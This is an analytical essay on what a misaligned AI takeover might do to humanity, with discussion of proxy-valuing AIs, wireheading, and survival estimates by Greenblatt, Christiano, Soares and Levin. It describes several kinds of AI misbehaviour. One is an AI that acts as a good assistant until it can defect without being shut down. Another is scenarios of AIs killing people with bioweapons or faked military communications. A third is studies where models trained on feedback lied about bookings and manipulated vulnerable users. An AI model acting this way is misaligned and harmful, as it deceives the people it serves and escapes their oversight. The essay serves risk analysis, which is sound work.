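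Such a dictatorship could be much harder to end than any on Earth. Human dictators get old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. An upload who controlled the system wouldn't age, and could use copies of himself as soldiers and officials. If he could double their number every day, he would have more than 8 billion after 33 days, enough to outvote everybody else. If he ran himself a thousand times faster than other people, he would have almost three years to think about each day's unrest. He could also pause or edit anyone who opposed him.

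A comment under *A world of competing human emulations* makes a related argument about a world without a takeover. The commenter doesn't expect governments to keep defending emulations' rights for long, because emulations on private servers couldn't rise up against a government. The simulation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would have no government outside it.

The AI could prevent all this fairly easily. It could run everyone at the same speed, limit copying, and make it impossible for residents to alter one another's minds or reach the system's controls. An AI that had digitised all of humanity would be able to enforce such rules.

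But an AI that only wanted to leave people alone might not think to make these rules. On Earth, leaving people alone gives them some protection, because nobody can delete a neighbour or make a billion copies of himself. In a simulation, residents have this protection only if whoever writes the software builds it in. The AI would have to care what people did to each other inside, and an AI that was content for the scans to exist, or to run undisturbed, would have no reason to care about that.

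## Manufactured contentment and human look-alikes

An AI might pay close attention to the people it keeps and still care only about whether they seem content. People who are doing well tend to smile, feel pleasure and thank whoever helped them. These signs are much easier to measure than welfare, so developers train AIs on some of them, especially users' approval. An AI trained this way could come to want the signs for their own sake.

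### From helping to faking

Suppose an AI comes to value human smiles. Before the takeover, it works as an assistant to Ruth, the nurse who fell out with her brother. She smiles for about ten minutes a day when it is useful to her. Electrodes in her face would make her smile all day, but people would almost certainly stop the AI from implanting them, so say it has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

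After the takeover, the AI can help Ruth much better, enough that she smiles for an hour a day. But by then the electrodes have a 99% chance of working. The AI could also use the food and power that keep one nurse alive to try to breed a hundred small creatures that do nothing but smile, with a 90% chance of success.

| What the AI does | Expected seconds of smiling a day before the takeover | Expected seconds after it |
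|---|---|---|
| Helps Ruth | 600 | 3,600 |
| Puts electrodes in Ruth's face | 86 | 85,500 |
| Breeds smiling creatures | 0 | 7.8 million |

The AI's preference is the same in both columns, but helping Ruth is its best option only in the first. The electrodes become the better choice once their chance of working passes 600/86,400, or about 0.7%. An AI that could wait would not try them until the odds were much better, because people might shut it down after a failed attempt. Until then it would look like a good assistant. The creatures produce about ninety times as much smiling as the electrodes from the same resources, so an AI that set aside a trillionth of its resources for smiles would devote all of it to the creatures.

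The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI meets the stated terms of its goal in a way that the people who set it never intended. John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, goes through Bostrom's example of programmers who try several times to revise the goal of making people smile. The AI first paralyses people's faces into grins. If its programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leaves them in a permanent "bliss loop."

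The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more general explanation in 2014. If a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. In Ruth's case the objective depends on her smile. Her comfort, freedom and friendships are among the other variables, and the AI will change any of them if that makes her smile slightly more.

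*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, says that a superintelligence told to make people smile would know what its programmers meant, but its goal would be the smile itself. A reader of the guide contrasts this AI, which has no ill will toward people, with fictional genies, which trick people on purpose to prove a point about rash wishes.

Another reader thought the danger was exaggerated, because one could tell an AI to make ten paperclips without disturbing the world. If the AI couldn't understand "without disturbing", the reader argued, there was no reason to think it would understand "ten paperclips" either. Bostrom himself called such stories "cartoon examples" in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, and didn't expect things to go wrong in those ways. The reader's point about instructions is fair, and language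 models now follow ordinary instructions sensibly most of the time. But an AI that has taken over is no longer following instructions. Any slight care it has for people is left over from training, and nobody specified what that care should involve.

The outcome also depends on which sign the AI has come to value. A chain of causes connects Ruth's welfare to the AI's training. Being better off makes her feel good, so she smiles or says thank you and then gives a high rating, which raises a number in a computer. An AI that valued her feelings would keep her in bliss, while one that valued only the number would change it directly and need neither Ruth nor any creature that resembled her. An AI would want look-alikes only if it valued the smile or the thanks, in the middle of the chain, and also cared that something living or human-like produced them. Look-alikes are therefore a fairly specific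 prediction, even if one accepts that AIs will value signs.

### Bliss, approval and look-alikes

If the AI valued pleasure, Ruth might live in a small room with a wire in her brain. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into parts of their own brains. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that some such electrodes made animals and people want more stimulation without liking it much, though most researchers had long assumed that the rats enjoyed it. An AI that judged pleasure by how eagerly people asked for more could fill its shelters with people who constantly craved stimulation but got very little enjoyment from it.

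Wireheading people wouldn't save the AI much, because it loses far more resources to the delay while it shelters them than to their upkeep. The main attraction would be reliability. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only ten paperclips and, once it seems to have them, keeps using resources to become more certain that there are ten. An AI that only wanted Ruth to be fairly content might do the same. Her mood depends on her patients, the weather and what she happens to remember about her brother, so the AI could be more certain of her contentment if it controlled her mood directly.

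If the AI valued people's approval of their own lives, it could change what Ruth thinks of hers and leave her feelings alone. She might go on working, grieving and quarrelling, and even be in pain, yet sincerely say she wouldn't change any of it.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a reason to think this kind of rewiring is unlikely. He thinks that an AI, on reflection, would probably endorse something less specific than wanting most people now alive to be in a particular state. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would rewire everyone, but it doesn't show that people would be safe. The AI might settle on wanting approval from anyone at all, which it could get without Ruth.

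A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave only about a 1% chance that preferences from training would lead an AI to spare people. The reader put a 99% chance, admittedly a made-up figure, on an AI that took over with some trace of human-related goals running crude simulations of humans who said "amazing work!!!" around the clock.

The best-known version of this outcome is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing. An AI called Agent-4 has a jumble of drives, mainly to do impressive research and to gain knowledge and resources. It designs a successor to make the world safe for Agent-4, and that successor reaches a secret compromise with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the AI that results from the compromise kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains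 and store the copies "for future study or revival." According to a footnote, this arguably means only a few people actually died.

By 2035, Agent-4's version of utopia covers the Earth. It includes bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves." They sit all day in office-like places, reading reports on what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

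The AI builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, then kills them because they have become too much of an impediment. It could have spared them at very little loss. According to one footnote, starting to colonise space a few years later loses only a tiny fraction of what the AIs could reach. According to another, if Earth were special to Agent-4, the AIs could preserve it and take material from Mercury and the asteroids. But none of the drives the scenario gives Agent-4 requires living people, since the creatures can supply the approval.

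This scenario isn't evidence that any of it will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, but they say in the introduction to *AI 2027* that they aren't particularly attached to this scenario and explored many other branches. The creatures appear in a single sentence, with a footnote about Agent-4's goals but no argument that an AI would be likely to make them.

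The history of dogs gives the comparison with corgis some support. In 2019, researchers comparing dog and wolf heads found that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, while wolves have little more than a few fibres. Raising the eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look larger and sadder. The researchers suggested that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, probably without meaning to. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves. People who liked an animal's company ended up with a different animal that was better at showing affection, without planning to replace the wolf.

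### Would it be bad to be content?

Look-alikes do nothing for Ruth, who is dead or in storage. It is harder to say whether wireheading or rewiring would be bad for her, because she would still be alive and might say she had never been happier.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on their brain would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine gives them only the feeling of it. If he is right, then hedonism, the view that a life goes well or badly for someone only because of how pleasant or unpleasant it feels, is false.

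Hedonists reply that people refuse the machine for other reasons, such as distrust of it, worry about those they would leave behind, or dislike of change. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the best explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In an online discussion of whether AI should rewire everyone's brain for maximum happiness, one commenter asked why people shouldn't just accept the uncomfortable conclusion and say yes.

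De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the role of status quo bias by asking people whether they would like to leave such a machine, rather than enter one. He told 72 American students to imagine that they had been in one all their lives, and gave each of three versions of the question to 24 of them.

| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
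| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing said about it | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of these students should have wanted to leave, at least for a life in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that the usual reluctance to plug in is no evidence that people value being in touch with reality. But when he said nothing about the life outside, 54% were willing to give up everything they knew to leave. Status quo bias should have made them stay, so it seems that reality, or at least curiosity about it, mattered to them.

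Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. When he put Nozick's original question to 79 people, 84% refused to plug in. In that version, people leave the machine briefly every two years to choose what comes next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 9% of those who refused gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to get out every two years. That is an objection to the breaks, which Nozick dropped in a later version where people plug in for life.

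Weijers then asked 82 other people about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in the real world. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and people had to say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on everyone else. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that about 55% chose the machine. The refusal is therefore far less universal than Nozick's question made it seem. But with so few people, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 44% and 66%, so a majority may not favour the machine.

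Other philosophers compare two lives that feel exactly the same. In Eden Lin's version, A lives in the real world and B has identical experiences in a machine. If A is better off, something other than experience matters. This comparison avoids status quo bias, but *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) criticises it because A gives up no pleasure to live in the real world. Someone could prefer A's life and still think a little extra pleasure would make up for the difference. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. But the other people in Second Life are real, and users can log out.

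The experiments suggest that perhaps half of people could accept a good simulated life, but we can learn much less from them about what the AI would do to Ruth. Nozick's machine offers novels, friendships and whatever else she likes, while a bliss loop offers one feeling for ever. She might accept the machine and be horrified by the loop. She would also lose more if the friends in her simulated world had no experiences of their own. The people in these studies chose for themselves or advised a stranger, whereas the AI would act on Ruth without asking her.

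Status quo bias also makes it useless to ask Ruth afterwards whether she wants the wire. If De Brigard is right, people tend to stay in whatever life they already have, so she would probably refuse the wire beforehand and probably refuse to have it removed a year later. An AI that cared about her could avoid the problem by giving the wire to people who wanted it and leaving the others alone.

### Caring about the actual cows

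Christiano wouldn't call any of these AIs kind, since by his definition someone who is kind to cows cares about the actual cows, not about things that look like them. To be kind in this sense, an AI would have to care about particular people who already exist, so that no look-alike could take their place. It might still wirehead Ruth herself, so it would also have to care about satisfying the wants she had before it changed them, and about what really happened to her, whatever its instruments recorded.

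Humans show that a mind can learn from signs of something and still come to care about the thing itself. Parents become attached to their children partly through the pleasure of being with them, but few would take a pill that made them believe their sick child was well if it left the child to die. Humans also watch films about invented people and keep dogs with expressive eyebrows, so the same learning can produce a preference for the signs as well as for the real thing.

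An AI is more likely to end up caring about the real thing if its training includes many cases in which the sign and the real thing don't occur together, and if developers reward the real thing in those cases. For example, they could reward an assistant for telling Ruth something true that annoyed her. But developers can reward only what they can detect, and they often use approval because they have no better measure.

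In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues produced a more extreme version of the problem on purpose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2025 conference paper, they trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to make bookings through a system that sometimes failed, and it learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it hadn't. In another, it talked to users about their personal problems and learned to encourage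 harmful things they were already tempted to do. It told a recovering addict called Pedro that he needed a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible to this sort of manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote, manipulated them, and behaved properly with the rest. The models could get the most approval by helping most users and manipulating a few. This is the same switch as in the table about Ruth's smiles, but without a takeover. Adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

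Real people also seem to reward flattery. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but people rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Ruth might likewise give a high rating to an assistant that told her she had been right about her brother.

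These studies show that training on approval can reward behaviour that harms the person who approves, but they don't establish that the models want approval. A model can learn to flatter out of habit, without a goal it would pursue in new situations. The users in the most alarming experiment were also simulated. Christiano lists training to please people and to appear kind among the reasons an AI might be slightly kind. If that training also rewards deceiving people whenever deception works better, it is weaker evidence that an AI would care about people in the way he describes than that it would like their approval.

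### When nearly right is worse than indifferent

An AI that cared about people in slightly the wrong way might cause suffering that an indifferent one would not. Brian Tomasik made this argument in a 2018 essay, *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has little reason to fill space with beings that can feel, but one with nearly human values would create many of them. If it were wrong about one important detail, they might all have terrible lives. Expected suffering could therefore rise before it falls as an AI's values get closer to human ones.

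The AI that breeds creatures to smile has no preference about how they feel, and a creature can smile without feeling well. If whatever holds their smiles in place hurts, the AI won't do anything about it. Dog breeding has already gone wrong in this way. The breeders weren't cruel, and most loved dogs, but they liked flat, baby-like faces and bred bulldogs and pugs to have them. Many of these dogs now struggle to breathe.

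Even with a small budget, the AI could cause a great deal of suffering. A trillionth of the stars within reach is at least a billion stars, which could support about 8 × 10³⁰ human-sized beings at 48 kilowatts per being. If only one in a trillion of these beings suffered badly, 8 × 10¹⁸ would be suffering, or a billion for every person alive today.

A simple mistake could also turn a good preference into its opposite. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training an early language model to write text that people rated highly when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed a second term, which normally kept the writing coherent, and with both reversed the model stayed fluent. People had been giving very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

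Such cases would probably be rare, because the AI's preference would have to require beings with feelings but specify the wrong feelings, and most mistakes wouldn't do both. An AI that wanted smiles could save resources by making dolls with no nervous system, and one that wanted sincere approval would find it harder to get from creatures in pain. Even if an AI made beings with feelings and didn't care how they felt, their lives would more likely be dull or mildly unpleasant than agonising, since agony usually has a specific cause. Greenblatt thinks stray preferences from training could lead to futures that are somewhat worse than nothing, but probably much less bad than if an AI set out to produce suffering.

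In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that barely missing the target would probably be catastrophic. They also doubt that engineers skilled enough to come that close would let the AI escape. If they are right, careful work on the whole of human values is unlikely to end in a near miss. Their argument is less reassuring about a stray liking for smiles or thanks, because an AI could pick that up even if its developers had no skill.

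An indifferent AI could also cause suffering. Bostrom describes "mind crime", in which an AI runs detailed simulations of people to learn about human psychology and then destroys the simulations. An AI that wanted only paperclips might do this while people could still resist it, and if the simulations could feel, it would have no reason to spare them distress. But it would have little use for them after the takeover, whereas an AI with a faulty liking for people might go on making them for as long as it had stars to power them. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering could therefore prefer the indifferent AI, even though it would kill everyone and the other AI would probably not harm people already alive.

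## How likely survival is, and what the estimate changes

Nobody can measure how often a takeover would end in any of these ways, but Greenblatt has put numbers on the steps behind his guess, so others can see which step they disagree with. In notes he wrote for Redwood Research in September 2025, he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies. Averaging over all the possible outcomes of such a takeover, he expects about half of the people now alive to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and when LessWrong later featured them, he was sorry that it hadn't featured a better post on the topic.

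### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt first considers the risk from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care about people or because they expect someone else to reward them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, so he estimates a roughly 70% chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough.

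He then allows perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning more than one part in a thousand. Such a motive would probably overcome the obstacles, so he cuts the 20% to 15%. That leaves a 28% chance (1 − 0.85 × 0.85) that expansion kills a large share of humanity. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

Greenblatt puts the chance that expansion kills everyone at 15%. He doesn't say where this figure comes from, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people, and he expects everyone to die in that case. If this is how he got it, he must think that even an insufficient motive saves somebody. For example, an AI that stopped too late might have sheltered a few cities. If every AI with an insufficient motive failed to build any shelters and so saved no one, the 15% would rise to 25%.

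He adds a 4% chance that the AIs wipe people out because they actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. He also guesses that, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills a quarter of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Would slight kindness reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
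| Industrial expansion | 15% | Yes |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | Hardly |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't | Hardly |
| Any of these | About 25% | Partly |

The chance that humanity escapes all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, which makes extinction about 22% likely. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore 25% + (0.35 × 75%), or about 51%.

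Since slight kindness affects only the first row, its effect on the total is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the AIs have some motive to spare people. If extinction from expansion happens only when they have none, and Greenblatt's other numbers stay the same, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × p, or about 1 − 0.91p.

Each ten points taken off p therefore add about nine points to the chance of extinction.

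### Payment from elsewhere

Greenblatt's 85% estimate includes the chance that the AI would spare people because someone else would give it something in return. For example, an expanding AI might eventually meet aliens who would trade resources for living humans.

The AI might also engage in acausal trade, responding to offers it predicts from civilisations it will never meet. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there are other branches of reality in which humanity kept control of its AIs. The people there could set aside resources for whatever a misaligned AI wants, on condition that it spares the people in its own branch. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano describes a version in which a surviving civilisation simulates AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation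 would have a reason to spare people.

Greenblatt thinks it very likely that somebody powerful cares about human survival, and even a tiny fraction of civilisations could offer an AI enough to spare people. He is less sure that an AI would care about such offers, or that those making them would have no better use for their resources. Soares told Christiano that one form of this reasoning, in which an agent cooperates because similar agents elsewhere would do the same, had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. But Soares found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

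A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a different doubt, that if AIs kill us, it will probably be because alignment is very hard, so humanity will have survived in too few other branches to have much to bargain with. This matters less if sparing us delays the AIs by only a month, which would lose them 17 trillionths of their resources. If humanity keeps control in one branch in a thousand, the survivors would have to give up about 17 billionths of their own resources to compensate the AIs in all the others. If humanity keeps control in only one branch in a billion, they would have to give up 1.7%, and they might well refuse.

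Payment could also secure an outcome that people wouldn't want. In the discussion reposted on GreaterWrong with Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes, a critic pointed out that some bidders might pay extra for a free humanity with its own star system, while others might want a zoo, or prefer untouched stored copies to a society that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. The critic thought payment was at most 50% likely to save people from something like death, and would have said under 1% if not for doubts about the reasoning itself. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider nearly as bad as being killed. The critic still suspected that aliens might respect people's wishes about as much as people respect those of trees.

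When the same critic asked how much of his optimism depended on payment, Greenblatt said maybe 60%, with the other 40% depending on AIs caring about people, and added that he didn't really know. He later estimated a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people, apart from any trade, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. At Ord's rate, a ten-billionth would cover a delay of about six months. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give AIs a reason to use as much, but only if they care about such trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome.

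If the two motives were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%. The conditions won't always hold, and Greenblatt agrees that the motives aren't independent. If humans, after careful thought, wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, he would expect less from both aliens and AIs.

By then he had also become less hopeful about the outcome. He thought there was a 35% chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something as bad to them, and perhaps a 25% chance of something effectively equivalent to extinction. If the 25% is for expansion alone, it replaces the earlier 15%, and the total chance of extinction rises to about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

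The critic allowed at most about a 25% chance that AIs would spare people out of niceness, and personally favoured a much lower figure. The reader who doubted that other branches could compensate AIs was more pessimistic, giving 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to compensation from humans in other branches, and 5–10% to trade with aliens, for a total of at most 12%. The table puts each of these figures into the formula and keeps Greenblatt's guess that 35% of people die on average when humanity survives.

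| Assumption about motives | p | Chance of extinction | People dead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs always have some motive | 100% | 9% | 41% |
| Greenblatt in September 2025 | 85% | 22% | 50% |
| Greenblatt's later figure for care, with no payment | 35% | 68% | 79% |
| The critic's upper limit for niceness, with no payment | 25% | 77% | 85% |
| The pessimistic reader, including payment | 12% | 89% | 93% |

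On these numbers, most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from trade with distant civilisations, because care alone would leave extinction more likely than not. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument about kindness but dismisses such trade should therefore be much more worried than Greenblatt is. The formula may also overstate how much care helps, since it assumes that any motive to spare people would save somebody.

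### Deaths that kindness would not prevent

Even if every AI had a motive to spare people, Greenblatt's other numbers imply that about two in five people would die. Most of these deaths would come from the takeover. He thinks the takeover might kill the majority of people or almost no one, depending partly on how powerful the AI is. A very powerful AI could win without killing many people, but a weaker one might need to kill a great many to be confident of winning or keeping its power. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill people. If there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from releasing a pandemic.

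Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Several commenters thought the comparison misleading because coup leaders want a population to rule and risk sanctions if they commit massacres, while an AI would need neither subjects nor customers. One argued that once robots could run the factories, an AI could release a virus to make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that if an AI was gaining power gradually, killing people early might only provoke a stronger response, and by the end it might no longer need to kill them. It might also want human allies in the meantime. He asked what an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

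Another commenter worried that an AI with enough working robots to rebuild might start a nuclear war by faking military communications. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people. Researchers writing in Scientific American likewise concluded that such a war would probably leave survivors. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. This supports Greenblatt's view that a takeover is much more likely to kill a large share of humanity than all of it. But the researchers mainly considered the initial disaster, and an AI could keep hunting the survivors.

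Greenblatt gives less weight to active ill will. He estimates an 8% chance that it causes many deaths, including the 4% chance of extinction. He suggests it could come from stray preferences left over from training, or from some other power paying an AI to threaten people. In the 2023 exchange, Christiano argued that training puts much less pressure on AIs to become spiteful than evolution put on humans, because spite would rarely earn an AI any reward. A commenter suggested that spite might arise anyway if developers trained AIs to compete with each other, or if they tried to teach an AI a sense of justice and ended up with one that wanted to punish people.

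### Other estimates and polls

Greenblatt had made a rougher estimate in 2023, in a comment on Soares's post. He first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die if it did. Together these make extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, he said his estimate that day was closer to a third. He later edited the comment to say 20%.

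In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at about 50%, counting every cause and not only indifference. Soares said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he hadn't seen a plausible way for humanity to continue without first going through something he would call death.

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly total extinction. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most such accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle are dangerous enough to kill only some people. He also expects people to fight back when they see that the oceans are about to boil, and then either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks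 an AI is unlikely to care just enough to avoid killing people deliberately but too little to mind killing billions by accident.

He gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That average is right only if nearly all the cases with few deaths are ones in which no takeover happened. If a fifth of those cases were takeovers, it would fall to about 67%. His argument is most convincing about wars and less convincing about an AI that has already won and is building shelters, because an AI that runs out of time could easily save some people and not others.

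Recent polls mostly don't measure the chance of surviving a takeover, because they don't cover what would happen after one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gives a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if progress is slow. These catastrophes could also come from misuse or accidents, and the estimates depend heavily on how likely the experts think a takeover is.

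The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In the September 2026 survey it reports, 40% of the national security professionals who responded saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths. Ten million is about one person in 800, so a catastrophe could meet this definition and leave almost everyone alive.

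*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online survey that opened in December 2025, shows how much the definition of doom matters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. The survey asked people to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom from a list that included a thousand humans on a space station, a thousand in a bunker, and everyone frozen until Earth cools down. About 80% of the 21 who answered didn't count losing control to an AI as doom. Twelve people estimated the chance that AGI would lead to mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15%.

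| Estimate | Assumes | What happens | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | Billions die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover | Everyone dies within 300 years | About 25% |
| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | Average share of people who die | About 89% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | AGI | Mass loss of life | 15% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Over 10% of people die in an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 10% (median) |

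All of these estimates are judgments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds that AI will wipe out humanity. The estimates also treat borderline cases differently, so two people who expect the same future could give very different numbers. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate counts some unwanted uploads as deaths, while his 2023 figures didn't count people as killed if the AI froze their brains and later revived them. Levin puts a small human zoo in the same category as extinction.

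### Is it misleading to say that everyone dies?

Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" in the title of their book, and Yudkowsky had already said much the same on podcasts. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that this claim would be deceptive if a reserve were a real possibility, because it could frighten people who care mainly about their own survival into supporting a cause that Soares supports for other reasons. The commenter compared it to climate activists claiming that everyone will soon die if the world misses its next emissions target.

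Soares agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he expects it to survive in confinement, but he didn't expect it to. As for stranger possibilities, such as aliens bringing people back, he pointed out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it.

This is a fair reply about aliens and simulations, but not about shelters, because a person who moves into a shelter and goes on living has survived in the ordinary sense. If Greenblatt is even roughly right, most takeovers leave some survivors and "everyone dies" is a poor description of what to expect, whereas if Soares is right, the phrase is accurate enough. So they need to agree on how likely survival is before they can agree on what to tell the public.

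Astral Codex Ten's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a similar split over tone. Both camps believe what they say, and each thinks its own tone works better. Those who prefer moderate claims hope to keep academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful hedging and might act if someone made the case plainly.

Talking about slight kindness could also make people complacent. In the 2023 exchange, a commenter worried that readers would take Christiano to mean a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a long and happy life. That might not sound much worse than halting AI indefinitely and dying of old age. Ruth, the 52-year-old smoker, might expect another 25 years without AI. If survivors of a takeover lived for a thousand years, and she cared only about her expected years of life, she would accept even a 95% chance of death, because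 a 5% chance of a thousand years gives her an expected 50. Her choice depends more on the thousand good years than on whether the risk is 50% or 95%. People who talk about survival should therefore also say that the AI might store, alter or confine the survivors.

Christiano replied that he objected to "everyone dies" because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He thought a 50% chance of death was in practice about as alarming as a 95% chance. The commenter thought 95% should be nearly twice as alarming. Christiano then guessed that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He thought this difference was small compared with whether people believed a takeover could happen at all. Another participant thought the lower figure might motivate people more, because they would think they could still change the outcome.

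### What the answer should change

Greenblatt says in his Redwood Research notes that people should probably act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%. In either case, people lose control and most of what they could have done with the universe. Christiano likewise considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and Soares cares mainly about the long-term future.

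All three care a great deal about what happens long after everyone now alive would have died anyway. But people who care mainly about their own lives also have some reason to agree with Greenblatt. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover that would kill half of humanity. A person's chance of dying in one is then 10%. If it would kill 90% of humanity instead, their chance is 18%, which is less than twice as high. By comparison, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thinks rapid AI progress makes a deadly catastrophe this century five times as likely as slow progress does.

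The handful of people who answered the relevant question in *Quick polls on AGI doom* gave a median answer that a 1% chance of doom is enough to make developing AGI unacceptable. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, it would need to be only 4% likely to reach that threshold. If the chance of extinction is 90%, a takeover would need to be just over 1% likely. Someone who accepts the threshold and thinks a takeover is 20% likely would oppose developing AGI in both cases.

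The likelihood of survival matters more for measures that would save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt mentions that failed takeover attempts could kill people, and better defences against pandemics might prevent some of these deaths even if an AI eventually took over. Such work looks more worthwhile on his estimate than on a sceptic's, because he gives the people it saves a good chance of surviving the takeover.

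The estimate could also affect what developers train AIs to want. In the 2023 exchange, one commenter suggested training AIs to be patient, so that they would be more willing to accept a delay for people's sake. But, as Greenblatt argues, patience also makes a takeover more attractive. Someone who thought a takeover was almost certain would therefore want patient AIs, while someone who thought people could still prevent one might prefer impatient ones.
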